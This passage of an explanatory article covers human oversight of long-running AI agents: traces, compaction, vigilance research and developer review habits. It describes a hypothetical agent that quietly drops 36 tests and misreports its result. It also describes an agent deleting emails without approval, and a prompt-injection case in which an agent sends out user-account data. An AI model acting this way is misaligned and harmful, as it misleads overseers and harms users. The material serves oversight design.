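# Dashboards and visualizations for human oversight of long-running AI agents

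## What an overseer of a long agent run has to work with

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task by taking actions on a computer, such as searching the web, editing files and running programs. Some agents now do this for hours or days with nobody watching. Dashboards and visualizations for human oversight are the screens, timelines, charts and summaries that let a person see what an agent is doing or has done, and correct it. Power station operators and air traffic controllers have relied on comparable displays for decades. But while power station operators watch a fairly fixed set of temperatures and pressures, a person overseeing an agent has to work mostly from large amounts of text, much of it written by the agent itself.

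### Agents, harnesses and traces

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. At the center of such a system is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or start a program by itself. The software around it does that. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness, which is now a common name for it.

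The harness runs a loop that starts by sending the model the user's instruction. The model returns a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, which returns the next tool call. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. The text the model receives at each step is its context, and the maximum length of that text is the model's context window.

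An agent run is one continuous piece of work, from the instruction to the final result. The trace, or transcript, is the record of that run, and the overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what the agent does wrong. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lists what two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, save by default: the user's messages, the model's reasoning, the text it shows to the user, every tool call with its exact arguments, and every tool result. Each entry has a timestamp. File formats vary by product, but most traces contain roughly this information.

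### Six entries from a six-hour run

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a test suite, the collection of small programs that check whether a piece of software still works. The agent spends six hours and 500 steps on the job. Six entries from the trace might look like this:

| Time | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Instruction | Cut the test suite from 40 minutes to under 10. Keep every check. |
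| 10:35 | Tool call and result | Edits the test runner so that it reuses stored results for unchanged code. 1,240 tests pass in 22 minutes. |
| 11:50 | Tool result | Test run aborts: disk full. |
| 13:10 | Agent's message | Some database tests fail at random. Allowing one retry. |
| 14:40 | Tool call and result | Moves 36 slow tests to a nightly job. 1,204 tests pass in 9 minutes. |
| 15:00 | Final message | The suite now runs in 9 minutes and all tests pass. |

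The entries show what the agent changed and when, how long the suite took after each change, and that 36 tests are no longer in it. The drop is easy to miss because 1,240 and 1,204 look alike and both lines show every test passing. An overseer can't tell from the entries whether the stored results are still valid, whether the database tests fail at random or have found a bug, or whether anyone has switched on the nightly job. The final message is accurate about the remaining tests but leaves out the developer's second sentence.

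Three kinds of fault occur in this run. The full disk is a *sudden fault*, which begins abruptly and produces an error message. The edit at 10:35 contains a *silent defect*, which causes no error message or failed test. The new test runner checks for changes in the program's code but ignores its configuration files. If someone breaks a configuration file next week, the runner will reuse an old passing result and the suite will still show as passing.

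*Drift* is a gradual change in an agent's goal, scope, standards or methods, made of steps that each look acceptable. An agent might add one retry for an unreliable test, which is ordinary practice, then allow three retries, later loosen a time limit, and finally move the slowest tests out of the suite. Many developers would approve each change separately, but together they replace the goal of keeping every check with the goal of lowering a metric, and no single log entry shows when that happened. Detecting drift requires a baseline of earlier behavior, and charting the comparison is a statistical problem.

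### How long runs and traces are

Most agent work is short. Anthropic found that in interactive use of Claude Code, the agent works for a median of about 45 seconds on a message before it stops. Oversight gets hard in the longest stretches, which grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Zhu and colleagues found a similar skew in 4,265 sessions they collected from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101, while one in a hundred had 1,438 or more.

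People who hand over research or whole software projects see longer runs than that. The 12 researchers and engineers interviewed for *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported runs from under half an hour to over 19 hours, and most spent at least an hour afterwards making sense of the output. In *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), an agent system developed a computer game over several days, in 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. At the far end, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and about six billion output tokens (a token is a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word). A person reading that much text at 250 words a minute, without a break, would need more than thirty years.

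Token totals can exaggerate the reading load, though, because the harness resends the accumulated history to the model at every step. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens in the *TraceLab* data, 52.6 billion were history that the system reread from a cache. Counts of steps or tool calls better indicate how much a person would have to read. Even by that measure, reading everything soon becomes impractical. In *AgentPProf*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe three failed attempts at a server setup task, with 489 operations in total, and estimate that reading the three transcripts would take hours. One session in a hundred in the *TraceLab* data is about three times that size.

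### Three jobs

What an overseer needs from a trace depends on when they look at it.

Live monitoring means watching a run in progress to see whether anything is going wrong that calls for an interruption. An overseer watching the test-suite agent live would see at 11:50 that the disk was full and could free some space before the agent wasted an hour on it.

An overseer who returns to a run after an absence needs to know what has happened since they left and whether the agent is still doing what they asked. For example, a developer who comes back from lunch at 13:15 finds a sensible-looking message about retries. To judge it, they have to work out what the agent did that morning while they weren't watching, preferably soon, because the agent is still working and correcting it now takes less work than correcting it at 15:00.

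In post-run review, the reviewer examines a finished run that usually nobody watched. They must decide whether to accept the result and determine which of the agent's choices it depends on. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which a researcher comes back in the morning to 46 experiments and 166 reports. Overnight, the agent had narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partly correct answers. The researcher can make little sense of the findings without knowing about those two choices, and asking the agent about them only works if the researcher already suspects that they exist. All 12 people interviewed said they had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why.

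### Counting what an overseer catches

To say whether a display helps with any of these jobs, one needs a way to score the person using it. The usual vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering. Suppose a reviewer goes through all 500 steps of the test-suite run, that 10 of the steps contain a fault, and that the reviewer either flags each step or lets it pass:

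| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty step | 6 hits | 4 misses | 10 |
| Sound step | 9 false alarms | 481 correct passes | 490 |

A hit is a fault the overseer notices, a miss is one they overlook, and a false alarm is a sound step they mistake for a faulty one. Prevalence is the share of inspected steps that contain a fault, here 10 in 500, or 2%. The hit rate is 6 of the 10 faults, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 9 of the 490 sound steps, or 1.8%.

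Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer could score a perfect hit rate by flagging everything. Signal detection theory splits performance into two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell faulty steps from sound ones (in medicine, the same word means the hit rate). The *response criterion* is how suspicious the reviewer must be before flagging a step. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty steps, which is the standard assumption, sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) and the criterion is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is about 2.3 and c is about 0.9, and a positive c indicates reluctance to flag.

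Separating the two quantities matters because a display can change one without the other. If a bright red warning panel only made the reviewer more willing to flag steps, bringing c down to zero, they would catch about 9 of the 10 faults but also raise about 59 false alarms. They would be no better at telling good steps from bad, yet the panel would look like a success in an experiment that reported only hits.

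The rarer faulty steps are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If only one of the 500 steps were faulty and the two rates stayed the same, the reviewer would still raise about nine false alarms, so at least nine in ten flags would be wrong.

Drift is hard to record in this table. If every step looks acceptable by itself, a scorer who marks steps one at a time will find nothing to count as a miss. The scorer has to mark a stretch of the run instead, or the difference between two points in it, and needs a rule for when the change became large enough to be a fault.

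### What may be missing from the record

So far the trace has counted as a complete record that is merely too long. In practice it has gaps.

The agent's reasoning is often hidden. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the reasoning text was encrypted for both Claude and Codex. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that no setting returns the model's raw reasoning. Someone overseeing a Claude agent can therefore read at most a summary of its reasoning, written by a different model. On the company's current models, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer requests that summary.

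Even full reasoning text may leave out what caused an action. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in their prompt mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested for causes by editing the prompt, rerunning the model 30 times and counting how often the behavior appeared. One model, answering without written reasoning, misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". When they tested reasoning models, they found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even from reading the reasoning.

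The reasoning can still be useful to an overseer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) swapped the written reasoning of two small models between pairs of cases that differed in whether a file was locked, and the next action largely followed whichever reasoning the model had been given. So the text can steer what an agent does while omitting why the agent wrote it. In the test-suite run, "some database tests fail at random" may well be what led to the retries. Only a rerun without the ten-minute target could show whether the agent would still have called the failures random.

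Another gap opens when the context window fills up. The harness then usually performs compaction, in which it pauses the agent, has a language model summarize the history, and replaces the history with the summary. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect the summary's errors from the compacted context alone. The summarizing model has to predict what will matter later, and *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that harnesses also differ in how much information they give the agent about the loss. In the *TraceLab* data, 9.7% of sessions went through at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions.

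Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how compaction affects instructions like "keep every check", which limit how an agent may do a task. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. Retention fell as the history got longer, which makes the problem worse for long runs. A log that preserves the full history can mislead the overseer, who sees the 09:00 instruction at the top of the trace and assumes that the agent still has it.

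Lastly, a trace records the tool calls that pass through the harness, but a call can set off much more than its entry shows. When the test-suite agent runs a script, the log holds the command and what the script printed. The script may also have started other programs, changed files or contacted a server. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *AgentSight* by asking a coding agent to build a software project. The project's documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, using a command disguised as a normal build step. Their tool caught this by recording activity in the operating system and matching it with the model's messages, which added about 3% to the running time. This kind of recording also can't show what a remote server does with a request it receives.

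## Why people miss rare and gradual signals

An overseer can miss a fault that is plainly visible in a trace. Psychologists have studied such misses since the 1940s, mostly with radar screens, X-ray images and cockpit gauges rather than text. People are more likely to miss a fault the longer they have been watching, when faults are rare, when the machine is usually right, and when the change is slow. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. A rest break, for example, won't make a slow change easier to see.

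### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. Radar operators worked eight-hour shifts at the time, according to Noyes's short history of the field. The airmen were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

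In 1948, Mackworth published the results of a test of how well people notice rare signals during a monotonous task. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face one step per second, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its moves, and participants had to report each skip. Among people who watched for two hours without a break, the detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on the alertness of tank crews. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

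Mackworth also tried several ways to prevent the decline. People who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered completely. Another group, who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call, did worse overall but improved sharply when the caller urged them to try harder. Telling people in advance when to expect more signals made no difference.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies of simple visual signals. Detection declined quickly but only slightly, and the decline was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Teichner considered the evidence weak because none of the studies met his original standards, most gave people too little practice, and some participants detected far more signals during the watch than in the test meant to establish their baseline. Losses were also larger for moving signals, which he attributed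 to tired eyes. Mackworth's pointer was a moving signal, so part of Mackworth's result may have little to do with attention.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A falling hit rate can come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter response criterion, and each needs a different display. If overseers can no longer tell faulty steps from sound ones, the display has to make faults stand out more. If they can still tell but have become reluctant to flag anything, the display has to change what they expect or make flagging easier.

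In 1963, two research teams used signal detection theory to study why observers miss more signals the longer they watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers grew more cautious about reporting signals, while their sensitivity (their ability to tell signals from noise) held steady. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the debate from there.

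In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that the reason people miss signals depends on the task. In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the sound itself. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness and compare each tone with it. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only among people who compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

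See and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in 1995, with a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 138 experimental conditions. Between the first and last periods of the watch, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardized scale, and the vast majority of conditions showed some loss. The average loss was 0.91 in seven conditions with slow presentation and no need to remember a standard, where Parasuraman's scheme predicted no loss. Presentation speed mattered most when people had to compare physical signals, such as brightness or loudness, from memory. The predicted loss in those tasks rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

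Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss is a measurement artifact, because false alarms are so rare in most vigilance tests that they can hardly fall any further. Suppose an observer has a true sensitivity (d′) of 3.3. Early in the watch, they detect 76% of targets and wrongly report 0.5% of the other items. Later they become more cautious, detecting 58% and wrongly reporting 0.1%, but their sensitivity stays the same. If each period contains only 75 non-targets, the researcher will usually record no false alarms in either period. d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, so researchers commonly substitute a small number such as 1%. The calculated d′ then drops from about 3.0 to 2.5, which looks like a loss of sensitivity even though the observer only became more cautious.

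To avoid this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for words that named four-legged animals and mixed in the names of other creatures as lures. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the methods and the reasoning, and Klein and Feltmate added that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) supports Thomson's conclusion.

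Another possibility is that the person sometimes stops paying attention altogether. An observer who looks away or daydreams for a minute produces no hits and no false alarms, which in the totals resembles a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. One study that tried to separate caution, lost sensitivity and lapses of attention found all three. When other researchers applied its method to a large existing data set, evidence for lapses replaced the evidence for lower sensitivity. So the increase in caution is well supported, but the loss of sensitivity may be smaller than See and colleagues thought. Many studies can't help settle this because, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out, researchers still rely too heavily on hit rates and reaction times.

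### Why attention gives way

People rate vigilance tasks, which involve watching for rare signals, as hard mental work. This evidence turned many researchers against the traditional explanation for missed signals, *underload*, which says that the watching is so undemanding that people become drowsy (Grier, 2003). In one experiment cited in the National Research Council chapter, stress hormones rose during a three-hour watch for slightly brighter lights, as they did in a busy task with levers, buttons and pedals. In another, people's ratings of their own fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes.

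Many researchers concluded that watching uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest restores. Others think the resource stays available but people gradually shift it to something else, such as their own thoughts, because the task is unrewarding. These theories make different predictions about feedback. If watching depletes the resource, telling people how they are doing might raise their overall performance, but it shouldn't stop that performance from declining over time.

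Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested this with 595 students. For nine minutes, the students watched characters flash for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero. Everyone had a ten-second pause between the five blocks, and half saw their accuracy score during it. On average, d′ fell by 0.17 per block without the score and by 0.03 with it. This difference is hard to explain if a resource had simply run out. Still, the task was short, one character in six was a target, and Robison and colleagues list four earlier publications in which feedback failed to improve performance.

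People may also start out expecting too many signals. Practice sessions usually contain a lot of them, so observers begin the watch ready to report and become stricter about what they report as they learn how rare signals are. Angus Craig's analysis of 30 studies supported this account. In *The Watching*, Gawron (2019) describes how this could become a cycle in which a stricter observer reports fewer signals, concludes that signals are even rarer, and becomes stricter again.

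Klein and Feltmate don't expect any single explanation to prevail, since each fits some of the data. Which explanation is right affects what a display could achieve. No screen design can restore a used-up resource, but a display can show people how well they are doing or how often faults really occur.

### From the laboratory to the job

Critics have long doubted that the decrement found in simple tests applies to real work. Some early researchers ran realistic simulations of sonar and radar searches and never saw it. The psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decrement, although the observers missed many signals throughout. But making a task more complex doesn't reliably prevent the decrement. In an experiment by Harry Jerison, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal.

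The decrement does appear in some realistic settings. In simulated sentry duty, soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours and fired at pop-up silhouettes. They took longer to detect targets as time went on, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

For agent oversight, whether a signal stays visible probably matters more than how realistic the task is. In his 1971 review, Broadbent concluded that people show no decrement for signals that stay visible until someone responds. A log that scrolls past during live monitoring shows each entry briefly, like Mackworth's pointer. A saved trace stays on the screen, so the reviewer can reread it and choose the pace. The vigilance decrement is therefore a stronger argument against watching agents live than against reviewing their runs afterwards. Post-run reviewers can still get tired and skim, but these experiments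 didn't measure that.

Parasuraman's distinction between comparing from memory and comparing what is on the screen also applies here. An overseer reading a trace from top to bottom has to remember that a test suite had 1,240 tests to notice that it now has 1,204. The National Research Council chapter recommends showing the reference standard next to the current signal so that nobody has to remember it. That advice came from research on tank crews, but it applies equally to traces.

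### Rare faults

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't depend on how long someone has been watching, and it occurs in searches where each image stays on the screen until the person answers.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, a long series of images without one made it sensible to answer "no" quickly, and people typically gave up on an image in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool.

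Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought people might overlook fewer rare targets than the earlier result suggested. When they let people correct their previous answer, people often did, because they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more realistic luggage images, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. So hasty key presses account for some of the misses in simple images, but people also miss rare targets for other reasons.

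Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 showed that rarity mainly changes the criterion rather than sensitivity. This helps explain why Gur and colleagues (2003) seemed not to find the effect in medicine. They varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest X-rays between 2% and 28%, and radiologists were equally accurate throughout, but the study's measure of accuracy was designed to ignore shifts in the criterion.

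The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists, who were experienced and motivated, missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. This is a single study, and the second review differed from ordinary work in more than how common cancer was.

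Agent runs may well fall in the range where the effect is strong. If one step in a hundred contains a fault, an overseer who checks steps one by one is in much the same position as Wolfe's volunteers in their hardest condition. Reading a tool call isn't the same as searching a picture, so we can't assume the 30% figure applies. But the mechanism is general enough to expect a similar effect, because after 90 sound steps, spending less time on the next one seems reasonable to the overseer.

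### Machines that are usually right

In vigilance and search experiments, people themselves look for the signals. An overseer's task is more often to check a machine that does the work and gets most of it right. *Automation complacency* is the failure to check such a machine often enough.

The standard experiment uses a simple flight simulator. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults who steered with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. The system normally corrected the fault itself, and the person had to step in when it didn't. For half the participants, the system's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every block. For the others, it switched between those two levels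 after each block.

Participants with the variable system soon noticed more than 80% of the faults that it missed. For those with a constant system, the detection rate stayed low through two hours of testing. It improved when the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but still didn't catch up with the other group's. People with a poor constant system, who had to catch seven faults per block, were no more alert than people with a good one, who had to catch two, so the rarity of failures can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed idea of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then stop examining it.

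Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people. The difference in detection between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When they removed the steering and fuel tasks, so that people only had to monitor, detection was very good and varying the reliability made no difference. Complacency in this setting seems to mean that people with other work give less and less attention to a machine that appears to be working well. A developer who starts an agent and then turns to something else is in the same position.

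Both reliability levels were unrealistically low. In a follow-up study, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed just once. In the version with several tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several jobs should check a machine that rarely fails only occasionally, and will then miss some failures through bad luck. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that people checked less often than they should have. This is a fair objection to blaming those people, but an organization that relies on them as a safeguard still has a problem, because the failures go unnoticed whether or not anyone was complacent.

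In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. She cites Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also lose the skills they no longer practice, which they need most when the machine fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

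People who no longer do the work are slow to notice that something has gone wrong and slow to take over, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it by having an expert system partly or fully automate navigation decisions. When the system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They could still report basic facts about the situation but understood less of what the facts meant. An overseer in the same position has read the latest entries in an agent's trace but can't explain why the agent chose one approach over another.

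Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when the controller reaches its limits. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. In the test-suite run, the agent's retries hide drift in the same way. Each retry makes a failing test pass, so the worsening trend doesn't appear in the results.

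### Changes too slow to notice

Everything so far concerns faults that a person could recognize at a particular moment. Gradual change removes that moment.

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (2000), Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed people photographs that changed slowly over 12 seconds, for instance with an object fading in or out. Many viewers missed the change, although it would have been obvious if it had happened all at once. In one experiment, people caught more changes when a blank screen briefly separated the original picture from the altered one. Slow changes don't produce the flicker that draws attention to sudden ones.

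Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated a scene one degree at a time, and viewers often accepted a very different view as the unchanged original. Their memory of the scene had updated along with the rotation, so each new view matched what they remembered. But when the picture jumped straight back to the starting view, people who had missed the whole rotation reliably noticed the change. This is useful to a designer because comparing the end with the beginning revealed a change that viewers had missed as it happened.

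People may also miss gradual changes when they judge conduct. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had people approve or reject other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar. Some estimates became inflated in small steps, and others jumped to the same level at once. Participants were less likely to object when the estimates rose gradually. Of the experiments here, this one is closest to an overseer approving an agent's steps one after another.

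That study needs caution, however, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies it, and this paper was not among the ones investigated. Köbis and colleagues (2017) also found evidence against the wider idea of a slippery slope. In their four experiments on bribery, people were more willing to commit a serious act when the chance came abruptly than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. The participants were committing the wrongdoing rather than watching for it, so the result doesn't contradict Gino and Bazerman, but it does show that small steps don't always make serious wrongdoing more likely.

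A person's standards can shift unintentionally. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This shift occurred even when people were warned about it or paid to be consistent. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

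Levari's participants widened their definition of a target when targets became rare, whereas Wolfe's volunteers missed a larger share of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. People who were told after each answer whether it was right became more reluctant to report rare targets, and people who weren't told became more willing. Feedback can't fully explain the difference, because the radiologists in the mammogram study got no immediate feedback and still missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare. Perhaps it also matters whether the difficulty lies in finding the target or in deciding what counts as one.

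An overseer could suffer from both effects. They might miss a rare silent defect because they have stopped looking closely, and object to a harmless file name because nothing worse has come up lately. If people judge each step against recent ones, they will also lower their standard as an agent's work slowly gets worse. A fixed baseline doesn't shift with recent work, which is the main psychological reason to display one.

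### What helps, and what it costs

Rest is the oldest remedy for the vigilance decrement, and Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour. But somebody else has to take over during the break, and that person doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the state of the plant before taking control. Very short breaks would reduce this problem, but the evidence for them is weaker. Ariga and Lleras (2011) reported that two brief switches to another task prevented the decrement altogether, but Ross, Russell and Helton (2014) did not get the same result.

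Feedback worked well for Robison and colleagues, and they cite about a dozen earlier studies in which it reduced or removed the vigilance decrement. Soldiers who trained with feedback to spot roadside bombs also did better on a later test without it, although their performance still declined over time. Gawron counts feedback among the methods that are hard to use outside the laboratory, because somebody has to know the right answers. The researcher knows them in an experiment, but nobody knows how many faults the overseer missed in a real agent run.

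Studies have found mixed results from adding a second observer, even though a second person could catch what the first misses. The National Research Council chapter cites five studies in which teams did better than single observers, one that found no advantage, and one in which the team did worse. It does not endorse the practice. Two observers also cost twice as much as one, and each may leave the checking to the other.

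Varying the reliability of automation had a large effect in Parasuraman's simulator, but doing this with an agent would mean deliberately making it worse. Handing the task back to the person from time to time is more practical. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that this improved people's monitoring of the automation, whether the handover followed a fixed plan or depended on how well the person was doing. An overseer of agents might do one step in fifty themselves and compare their result with the agent's. This would take working time, and it is impossible if the agent does things that the overseer can't.

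The last option is to plant known faults among the real material. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners then learn that the item was a test and whether they caught it. The method raises the prevalence of threat images and supplies the missing feedback. It also gives an estimate of each screener's hit rate, which is otherwise unavailable on the job.

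Laboratory support for the idea is reasonable but indirect. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making people less reluctant to report rare targets, and most of them failed. Interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got full feedback did work. People stayed more willing to report targets for a while afterwards, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. They found more targets but also raised more false alarms, because their sensitivity hadn't changed. Results from the field are less encouraging. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray screen, so they don't isolate the effect of the planted images.

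Planting faults in agent traces would have considerable drawbacks. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 steps a day, of which five are faulty. Raising prevalence to about 5% would take 45 planted faults, so nine in ten of the faults the overseer found would be fake. Gawron compares false signals to crying wolf and warns that they can give operators a wrong picture of the system's condition. She also cites an experiment in which irrelevant signals greatly slowed people's detection of the real ones. The planted steps would have to look real, because people can otherwise learn to recognize them. They would also have to appear only in the overseer's copy of the trace, never in the agent's context or files.

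People can also plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening, in which some illegal items were common and others extremely rare. Players did very badly at finding the rarest items, even though they often found others. Planting dozens of failed tests and deleted files may therefore keep an overseer alert to those faults but do little to help them notice a kind they have never seen. Drift is even harder to plant because a single fake step can't contain it. Someone would have to fabricate a whole stretch of a run in which each step is acceptable but the overall direction is wrong.

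## How closely people check agents in practice

Studies of radar operators and airport screeners are only a rough guide to how people oversee AI agents. Since 2025, researchers have interviewed, filmed and tested software developers who use coding agents, and have examined public records of how people review agents' code. Developers have an advantage over many other overseers because they can usually read and test what the agent made, but they still miss a lot.

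### Little watching, much reviewing

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning during a run. Those who did look skimmed the log. The developers put their effort into writing rules and plans beforehand and into reviewing the result.

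The researchers suspect that this was because the developers had split their work into small pieces. Each run was short, so it was easier to wait for the result than to follow along. Correcting an agent during a run also seemed to achieve little. One developer said that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

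People seem to leave even six-hour runs alone. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers working on their own projects and then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise agents. The developers distinguished monitoring from waiting, which meant leaving the agent running and doing something else. One used the time to plan the next task, and another watched YouTube. They sometimes did this when an agent could work for a long time without input, which is when they could miss the most. The researchers also tagged passages in 30 Reddit threads and found 366 about reviewing finished work, 73 about monitoring and 74 about waiting. Those counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

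Some developers watch their agents work. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten developers for up to two and a quarter hours each. They sorted the developers into four groups, whose average time spent watching the agent work ranged from 11% to 38% of the session. But the developers knew they were being recorded and had no other work to turn to, and a screen recording can't show whether anyone is looking at the open window. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite data from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking but also interrupted it more often, so they must have been looking at least now and then.

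Few developers seem to want to watch agents all the time. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred to check in at milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was that a subtle bug would pass review. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that draws the structural changes an agent has made to a codebase. Participants mostly opened it after a large change or a failed attempt at debugging, and 8 of 12 agreed that it was most useful at specific moments.

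### Cues and shortcuts

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on rough cues to decide when to check an agent they weren't watching, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns. One said that after half an hour to an hour the agent "starts doing random things" that nobody had asked for. Some developers on Reddit used cues closer to the work itself, such as whether the agent got stuck, changed its success criteria or added work that wasn't in the plan. One treated anything outside the plan as a problem even if it looked reasonable on its own, which is a sensible rule against drift. None of these cues would reveal a silent defect in a short run that followed its plan.

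Reviewers also take shortcuts once a run has finished. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four:

- judging the agent's plan and assuming that the agent followed it
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is right
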